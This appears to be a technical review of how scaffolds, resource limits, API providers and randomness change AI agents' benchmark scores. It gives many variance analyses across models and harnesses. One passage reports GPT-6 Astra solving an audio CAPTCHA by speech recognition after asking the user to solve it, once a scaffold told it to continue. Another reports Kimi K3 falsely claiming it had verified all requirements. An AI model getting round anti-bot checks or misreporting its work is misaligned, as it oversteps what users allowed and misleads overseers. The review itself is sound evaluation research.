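Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, but an agent can also repeat a broken command until its budget runs out. OpenHands guards against this by ending a run after several identical failing actions. In Li and colleagues' study, this rule ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required content. On one task, Kimi designed a solution but then sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the faulty call under openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

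A scaffold can warn the model before ending the run. Fan and colleagues' scaffold sends a reminder after five identical calls and stops the run only after eight identical calls that fail.

Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a reply reaches the maximum length. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. Of the 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 scored above zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a similar case with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent on one set of tasks. Based on the logs, the likely cause is the limit on reply length. Replies hit the limit in 52 of the Claude Code runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

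Some models stop too early on their own. Fan and colleagues tested a written plan that the model updated and received again before every call. Without the plan, the median SWE-bench run of Nemotron-3 30B lasted five turns, and 69% of its runs ended without an edit. With the plan, the median run lasted 40 turns and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the 550B model, the plan mostly cut repeated checks after a fix. Its costs fell by about 30%, and its success rate fell from 67.8% to 65.8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

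An agent may also stop because its own check is wrong. Kimi K3 failed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it reported at the end that it had verified every requirement. One task required a simulated games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared its output with the wrong frame of a model it had built, found no differences and declared success. openJiuwen then prompted it to check every requirement again. Kimi spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison, and the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed.

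Prompting a model to continue can raise its score in ways that a user may not want. GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, on the same task in three scaffolds. Each time, the model stopped and asked the user to solve the CAPTCHA. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, and the model scored zero. openJiuwen twice sent a generic message to continue, and the model then used speech recognition to solve the audio version and completed the task.

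Li and colleagues conclude that usable feedback matters more than the number of features in a scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on all three benchmarks in PI, which has four tools, than in DeepSeek Harness, which has 26. openJiuwen's prompt to re-check the work appeared on 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it did not decide the outcome of any matched pair the researchers read. In contrast, a simple time limit prevented failure on the GIMP task.

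The logs make this explanation plausible, but the study did not test it by changing one feature at a time. It counted one run per task, and the scaffolds also differed in their instructions and limits. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves. On two of the benchmarks, they had it report the remaining time before each call.

### Whether recovery belongs to the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent as a feedback-control system, like a heater with a thermostat. At step t, the system has a state sₜ, which includes the conversation and any stored memory. The scaffold selects a context c(sₜ) from that state, and the model π chooses an action aₜ. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffold's controller C updates the state:

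aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

sₜ₊₁ = C(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The model keeps no memory between calls and receives only the context that the scaffold selects, including any record of earlier calls. Zhang and colleagues define three quantities, stability, context drift and control lag, and attribute them to the scaffold. A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows. Context drift measures how far the contents of the window have moved from the original task information. Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and a corrective signal reaching the model.

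They conclude that error recovery depends on the scaffold, not the model. A better model, they argue, makes fewer errors but doesn't recover from them any better.

This account fits the GIMP case well, because PI's shell returned nothing, so even a much better model could not have reacted once the command was running. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) also found that each of three scaffolds had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models they tested.

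However, models started 180 of the 192 responses to failure signals in Li and colleagues' sample, usually by diagnosing the fault. Different models also responded differently in the same scaffold, as when Kimi K3 kept repeating a malformed edit in OpenHands. The chance of recovering from an error is therefore better described as a product of two factors:

P(recovery) = P(usable signal) × P(repair, given the signal)

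The scaffold largely determines the first factor. The second depends heavily on the model, although a clearer error message can raise it. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim, a better model can therefore recover from more errors in the same scaffold, but only if the scaffold returns a signal.

The figure of 180 out of 192 does not measure how much the scaffold contributed. It leaves out failures that produced no signal, covers only two scaffolds, and counts any repair the model started as the model's own, even if a time limit made the repair possible.

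Zhang and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that both matter. Their most elaborate scaffold added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to earlier states. Scores rose by 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to better verification and recovery, but they did not measure stability, drift or lag in these runs.

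### Automated scaffold optimisation

Engineers usually improve a scaffold by reading the logs of failed runs and editing the code. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system in which AI agents do this work. It started with an agent made of GPT-5.4 and a scaffold whose only tool was the command line. In each round, this agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent diagnosed the failures, and a third edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested the predictions, and AHE reversed edits that had not worked.

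Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The best version scored 77.0%, compared with 69.7% for the original scaffold and 71.9% for Codex. Lin and colleagues then added parts of the final scaffold to the original one at a time. The stored lessons from earlier runs raised the score to 75.3%, the new tools to 73.0% and the new control code to 71.9%, but the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to more than the full scaffold's gain, partly because several parts prompted the agent to repeat the same checks. AHE correctly predicted about half of the tasks that improved but only 11% of those that got worse.

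In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the code, scores and logs of every scaffold tried so far and had it write new ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds the search started from.

Both systems used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. When many versions are compared on one set of tasks, the winner's lead is probably due partly to luck and partly to features that suit those tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split, and they checked their scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. That check can find memorised answers but cannot rule out a subtler fit to the benchmark.

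Most of the gain that AHE's scaffold made on Terminal-Bench did not carry over to the new tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It scored 75.6% there and the original scaffold scored 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, although AHE's scaffold used 12% fewer tokens.

Meta-Harness has better evidence of transfer outside coding. Its scaffold for classifying text averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. Another scaffold, which retrieved solved examples for mathematics problems, raised scores on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. All five are described as held out in the paper's abstract, but Lee and colleagues had used one of them to choose the scaffold, and the other four also improved.

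AHE's scaffold did transfer to other models on the original 89 tasks. Three models from other developers gained 5.1 to 10.1 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points when its reasoning setting was lower or higher than in the search. AHE's main gain was 7.3 points, and its only double-digit gain was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at just 51.7%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite "double-digit" gains from AHE as evidence that better models will still need elaborate scaffolds.

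A scaffold that suits one version of a model can also hold back the next. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a system that alternates between training a model and training its scaffold on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One saved scaffold lowered success by 4 points with an earlier version of the model and by 17 points with a later one. In one failed run, a record-keeping bug made the scaffold miss an action the model had already completed.

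## Machine limits, API providers and chance

The same model can score differently in the same scaffold because its commands run on a machine with limited memory and time, its replies come through a server that may cut them short, and it rarely writes exactly the same reply twice.

### Memory and time limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The software that runs a container reserves a set amount of memory for it and kills it if it exceeds a second set amount. Anthropic had set both to the amount Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's machines tolerated such spikes.

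Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, compares six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the tightest one, with a p-value below 0.01. If resources made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 100 experiments.

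Tripling the recommended resources reduced container faults from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score changed no more than chance could explain (p = 0.40). Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Then removing the limit entirely reduced faults by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a pass, that would explain less than half of the rise. The agents were also succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

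A memory limit can favour some language models over others. In one task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some language models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Anthropic found that more resources helped all the Claude models it tested, but by different amounts. It did not publish the figures for each model, so the experiment does not show whether a memory limit can reverse a ranking.

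The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed their limits twice. In May 2026, they reported that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates to August 2026, applies Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. According to Terminal-Bench, the maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

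These limits make machine size less likely to affect the ranking, but they also reduce the advantage of solutions that use fewer resources. For version 2.0, Anthropic had suggested a ceiling of three times the recommended amounts, which would prevent most crashes and still penalise very wasteful methods. Because either choice changes the test, Terminal-Bench now gets a new major version number whenever the limits change, and models have to be tested again.

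### API providers and formats

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so an evaluator can often choose between several companies that sell access to it. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6, two versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model.

Many of the differences came from faults in the service. Some providers refused requests because Epoch AI had sent too many in a short time. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Under this rule, a model that would answer 77% of questions correctly scores about 69% if one request in ten never gets through. Other providers returned empty replies or cut replies off before they reached the advertised maximum length. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss scored the same at its low, medium and high reasoning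 settings because OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, did not transmit the setting correctly.

Epoch AI calls the API provider the largest source of variance in evaluation results, especially for open models. Its experiment probably overstates the effect on published scores, because Epoch AI normally resolves provider errors before publishing. Truncated replies and ignored settings are harder to catch because they can look like ordinary wrong answers. Faults were more common with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3, and evaluators are under the most pressure to publish quickly when a model is new.

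Providers can also run the same model in different ways. For example, one may store the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 and compared the replies, token by token, with those of a reference copy on a local machine. Some hosts diverged from the reference much more than others. *DiFR* treats divergence as evidence of a different configuration, which does not necessarily make the answers worse.

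*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model mostly charged close to the official price but differed widely in speed and maximum context length. A slow host can lower an agent's score if the task has a time limit. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect.

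The request format can change a model's score even when the host stays the same. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported on tau-bench, where an agent serves a customer played by a second language model. MiniMax (2025) gives the scores as 87 and 64 on tau²-bench, a later version of the test, and attributes the lower score to the loss of the model's reasoning between turns. Its M2 model reasons before each tool call and works best when it can reread that reasoning later. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format has no field for returning earlier reasoning to the model, so many applications discard it. Anthropic's format has such a field, but some applications leave it empty.

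| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The format is therefore only an indirect cause. MiniMax added a reasoning field to its own version of the OpenAI format, which lets the model keep its reasoning there too. MiniMax has a commercial interest in steering users to its own API and does not say how many runs the figures come from. The SWE-bench difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a 23-point gap is much harder to explain that way.

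### Variation between repeated runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

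Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of its output depends on that token.

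In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run searched one file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

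Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the model's recommended temperature for all six pairs of model and scaffold. In one scaffold, temperature 0 also lowered the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore weaken the agent and still get different scores on repeated runs.

The range across ten runs overstates the likely error of a single run, because it compares the highest score with the lowest. The standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from their average, had a median of 1.5 points across the 12 combinations. The difference between two independent single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead based on one run each is weak evidence that one agent is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an experiment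 needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference. The three models are well below the current frontier, and the scores of frontier models may vary more or less.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Repeated runs on the same tasks show only part of the uncertainty. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its designers could have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. The standard error estimates how far a score is likely to be from the model's average over all such tasks. For a proportion p of n independent tasks, each attempted once, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

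SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 77% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions,

SE = √(0.77 × 0.23/198) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Here that is about 6 points, so the interval runs from 71% to 83%. If evaluators drew many sets of 198 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average. Epoch AI got scores from 74% to 80% for gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, all within this interval. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

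Repeated attempts at the same questions help less than new questions do. If the model attempts each question K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(V₁ + V₂/K)/n

where V₁ is the variance due to some questions being harder than others and V₂ is the variance due to the model's answers changing from one attempt to the next. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V₁ is 1/12 and V₂ is 1/6. Four attempts per question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

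Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on repeated runs alone. That would be correct only if the benchmark's tasks were the only ones that mattered. Including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks would make close rankings even less certain. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard that Harbor hosts, the top four entries in September 2026 scored between 86.7% and 87.4%, with stated margins of 1.4 to 1.9 points. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task out of 74.

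The usual interval is also too narrow on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets every question right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or Wilson's interval, an older formula that works better with small samples.

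### Comparing models on the same tasks

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether one model is better than another. If the two models attempted different tasks, the uncertainties in their scores add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When both attempt the same tasks, this formula overstates the uncertainty, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores together. A paired comparison subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and then computes the standard error of those differences. Its variance is

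Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same tasks, and a larger covariance reduces the variance of the difference.

Suppose one model solves 120 of 200 tasks and another solves 104, a difference of 8 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to 17.7, so the models could be equally good. Now suppose the task-by-task results show 22 tasks that only the first model solved and 6 that only the second solved. The paired standard error is 2.6 points and the interval runs from 2.9 to 13.1, which excludes zero. The paired calculation is more precise because it takes into account that both models solved or both failed each of the other 172 tasks.

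Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. By that rule, two models scoring around 77% on GPQA-Diamond must differ by about 6 points for the difference to be significant, compared with about 8 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Averaging several attempts per question makes even smaller differences detectable, because variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without either method, 8 points with one of them and 2 to 4 points with both.

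Pairing works equally well for comparing two scaffolds with the same model, but it cannot make a very small experiment reliable. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench. Each model attempted the same 15 retail customer-service tasks once per scaffold, at temperature 0. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

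| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (actions without written reasoning) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o had the largest spread, from 6 to 10 of the 15 tasks (0.267). The ranking also changed, with GPT-4o tying with Sonnet under Act and coming last under ReAct. But when Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool calling and changed nothing, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That difference of 0.133 is half the largest spread in the table and bigger than most of the gaps between models. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 passes out of 15 is 48% to 89%.

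The paired results are not conclusive either. GPT-4o's results with tool calling and ReAct differed on eight of the 15 tasks, with tool calling doing better on six and ReAct on two. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven among eight tasks would occur 29% of the time. The corresponding figures for Sonnet and Haiku are 38% and 45%. ReAct came last for all three models, which is a reason to test it again, but the three results are not independent because the models were tested on the same 15 tasks.

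Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also calculate that the choice of scaffold accounts for 2.9% of the variance in results and the choice of model for 0.8%. They rely only on which figure is larger, but with one attempt at each of 15 tasks, even that could change on a rerun. A larger experiment could settle this. If GPT-4o attempted 60 tasks and the results split 24 to 8, the same proportions as before, the p-value would fall from 0.29 to 0.007.

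## How much the scaffold matters compared with the model

Several studies from 2025 and 2026, all larger than the tau-bench experiment, also ran the same models in different scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 0.3 to nearly 48 points, depending on the study and the model.

### The claim that scaffolds matter more

Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of scaffold often changes scores at least as much as the choice of model when comparable frontier models attempt long tasks. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Long tasks here are those that take many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management. The thesis doesn't cover short tasks or comparisons between a strong model and a much weaker one.

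Testing it requires a grid in which every model runs in every scaffold. The variance of the scores in the grid then splits into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(average of B over scaffolds) + Var_H(average of B over models) + interaction

B is the score, M is the model and H is the scaffold. The first term measures how much the models differ after each model's scores are averaged over the scaffolds. The second measures how much the scaffolds differ after each scaffold's scores are averaged over the models. The interaction is the variance left over because some models gain more than others from a given scaffold.

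Zhang and colleagues' own grid has three models and three scaffolds, with two runs of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each cell.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The model averages differ by at most 1.8 points, while the scaffold averages differ by up to 10. By the formula, the model accounts for 3% of the variance, the scaffold for 88% and the interaction between them for 9%.

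In Zhang and colleagues' headline comparison, the variance across scaffolds is 7.8 times the variance across models. For a given model, the variance across scaffolds averages 18.48 squared points, and for a given scaffold, the variance across models averages 2.37. Both averages include the interaction between scaffold and model, which makes the ratio smaller than the ratio of about 30 between the scaffold and model terms alone.

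The design favours this result. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, but built the scaffolds to differ, with no retries, context compression or checks in the minimal one. The grid therefore shows that scaffold variance can be much larger than model variance, but not how often it is. They don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they concede that "comparable" has no independent definition yet, since the leaderboard scores used to choose the models also depend on scaffolds.

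They say a grid of comparable models on long tasks would count against the thesis if it showed more variance across models than across scaffolds.

### Five models in four scaffolds

Li and colleagues report the largest grid of current models. The table shows their scores on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and omits the two native scaffolds because each ran only one model. DSH stands for DeepSeek Harness.

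| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Average | 32.4% | 31.4% | 27.9% | 34.6% | 31.6% |

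The model term is the average squared distance of the five model averages from the overall average of 31.6%:

(22.4² + 9.3² + 7.7² + 14.5² + 24.8²)/5 ≈ 295

The same calculation for the four scaffold averages gives

(0.8² + 0.2² + 3.7² + 3.0²)/4 ≈ 6

The total variance of the 20 scores is 334, which leaves 33 for the interaction between model and scaffold. The model accounts for 88% of the variance, the scaffold for 2% and the interaction for 10%, which is nearly the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result.

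Much of the model term comes from including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which solved few of these tasks in any scaffold. With only Claude and GPT in the grid, the model's share falls to 42%, the scaffold's rises to 13% and the interaction's to 46%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The interaction between model and scaffold is large because the two models respond so differently to the same scaffolds. Claude leads GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30.16 points in PI, a swing of about 38 points. GPT also leads by 17.46 points in DSH and by 12.70 points in openJiuwen.

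However, each score comes from one counted run of 63 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. If every outcome were independent, chance would contribute on average about 4 squared points to the scaffold term of the full grid, compared with the observed 6, and about 17 to the interaction, compared with the observed 33. In the two-model grid, chance would contribute about 14 to each term, and the observed values are 13 for the scaffold and 47 for the interaction. These estimates are probably too high, because all the configurations attempted the same tasks. Even so, the scaffold term could be mostly noise in both grids, while the interaction in the grid of Claude and GPT is probably real.

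GPT's advantage over Claude clearly depends on the scaffold, but it is less certain that the ranking reverses. GPT leads by 19 tasks in PI, which is more than three standard errors. Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, which is less than one standard error, so the two models could be equally good there.

The result for this pair also depends on which version of Zhang and colleagues' thesis is tested. The average variance is 90 squared points across models and 60 across scaffolds, which counts against the thesis by their criterion. But they also state the thesis as a claim that the scaffold and interaction terms together outweigh the model term. That version holds here, because those two terms make up 58% of the variance.

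Li and colleagues tested the same models and scaffolds on TUA-Bench, which has 120 general command-line tasks, and ALE-CLI, which has 99 tasks from professional work. The model's share was 33% on both benchmarks. The scaffold's share was 30% on TUA-Bench and 36% on ALE-CLI, and the interaction's share was 37% on TUA-Bench and 31% on ALE-CLI. All five models did reasonably well on these benchmarks, and their averages differed by at most 9 points, compared with 47 points on Terminal-Bench 4.

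The best scaffold also changed with the benchmark for four of the five models. Only Kimi scored highest with the same scaffold on every benchmark: openJiuwen, which beat the next best by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Models did not always score highest with their native scaffolds. Claude did best with Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.94 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT never scored highest with Codex, though it was never more than 4.76 points below its best score.

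### Large differences on GAIA and HAL

Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses and design of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data. Five models attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, three times per scaffold. The scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-then-executor, and a planner-actor-rater, which uses separate calls to plan, act and review progress. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

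| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs left out | Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty runs ended because Anthropic's API returned an error code that its client software could not read. At level 2, the error mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds. With those runs left out, Opus scored 84% in planner-actor-rater and 56% in ReAct, a gap of 28 points. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points.

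Neither figure is quite right. Counting the faulty runs as wrong penalizes the scaffold for a software fault. Leaving them out may remove some of the harder questions from the planning scaffolds' results but not from ReAct's, because the fault occurred when the model fetched web pages. The true gap for Opus probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

ReAct also had different tools, despite Starace's plan to keep them the same. It had a web browser that kept its state between calls, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two planning scaffolds had almost the same advantage over ReAct for Opus, which either the loop or the tools could equally explain. Haiku's level 1 results are the cleanest evidence that the loop affects scores, because they differ between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. Haiku scored only 22.6%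 in planner-then-executor, clearly below its score in planner-actor-rater.

Even larger gaps appear on HAL, a leaderboard that runs agents on nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares scaffolds built for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold used on several. The specialist scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. According to Zhang and colleagues, switching from the specialist SWE-Agent to the generalist scaffold on that subset lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. o4-mini's score fell by nearly 48 points.

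These gaps show how much a customer could lose by choosing an unsuitable scaffold. They are weaker evidence of how much the choice between two good coding agents matters, because SWE-Agent has a custom interface for editing code and the generalist scaffold doesn't.

A specialist scaffold can also raise scores illegitimately. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold supplied with tau-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples, and they dropped the scaffold's results.

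### Studies that found small differences

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three scaffolds, both on all 642 tasks of a repaired coding benchmark and on the 51 hardest. Pi is the scaffold that Li and colleagues call PI.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 43, 44, 44 |
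| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 29, 21, 32 |

Dan and colleagues calculated the spreads before rounding. The differences between scaffolds were not statistically significant for GLM-5.3. For Kimi K3, only the difference between Pi and OpenCode was significant. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in either of the other two scaffolds.

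In February 2026 METR tested whether native scaffolds would improve its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex for comparison. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

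Given METR's result, the native scaffolds are unlikely to provide a large benefit, though the result doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equal. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each native scaffold with whichever of its own two seemed better for that model. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result, so a shortage of tokens was probably not the problem.

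*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a different and larger set of command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect.

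*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case that the scaffold has small effects. Its 100 tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, take investment bankers five hours on average. An automated grader marks the files against a rubric, usually with more than 100 criteria, and gives partial credit. Lau and colleagues ran two models three times in each of three scaffolds.

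| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 56.7 |

Changing the scaffold changed Opus's score by 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. The tasks are long and the models are close in ability, yet the average variance across models is nearly five times the average variance across scaffolds. By Zhang and colleagues' own criterion, these results are evidence against their thesis. However, all the differences are small, and two models are too few to estimate well how much models vary.

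### Why the results differ

Applying the same formula to every grid of average scores makes the studies easier to compare. Each range in the table is the highest average minus the lowest, calculated separately for models and scaffolds.

| Grid | Range of models (points) | Range of scaffolds (points) | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 10.0 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
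| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 47.2 | 6.7 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| The same, Claude and GPT only | 13.1 | 9.5 | 42% | 13% | 46% |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 7.1 | 6.4 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
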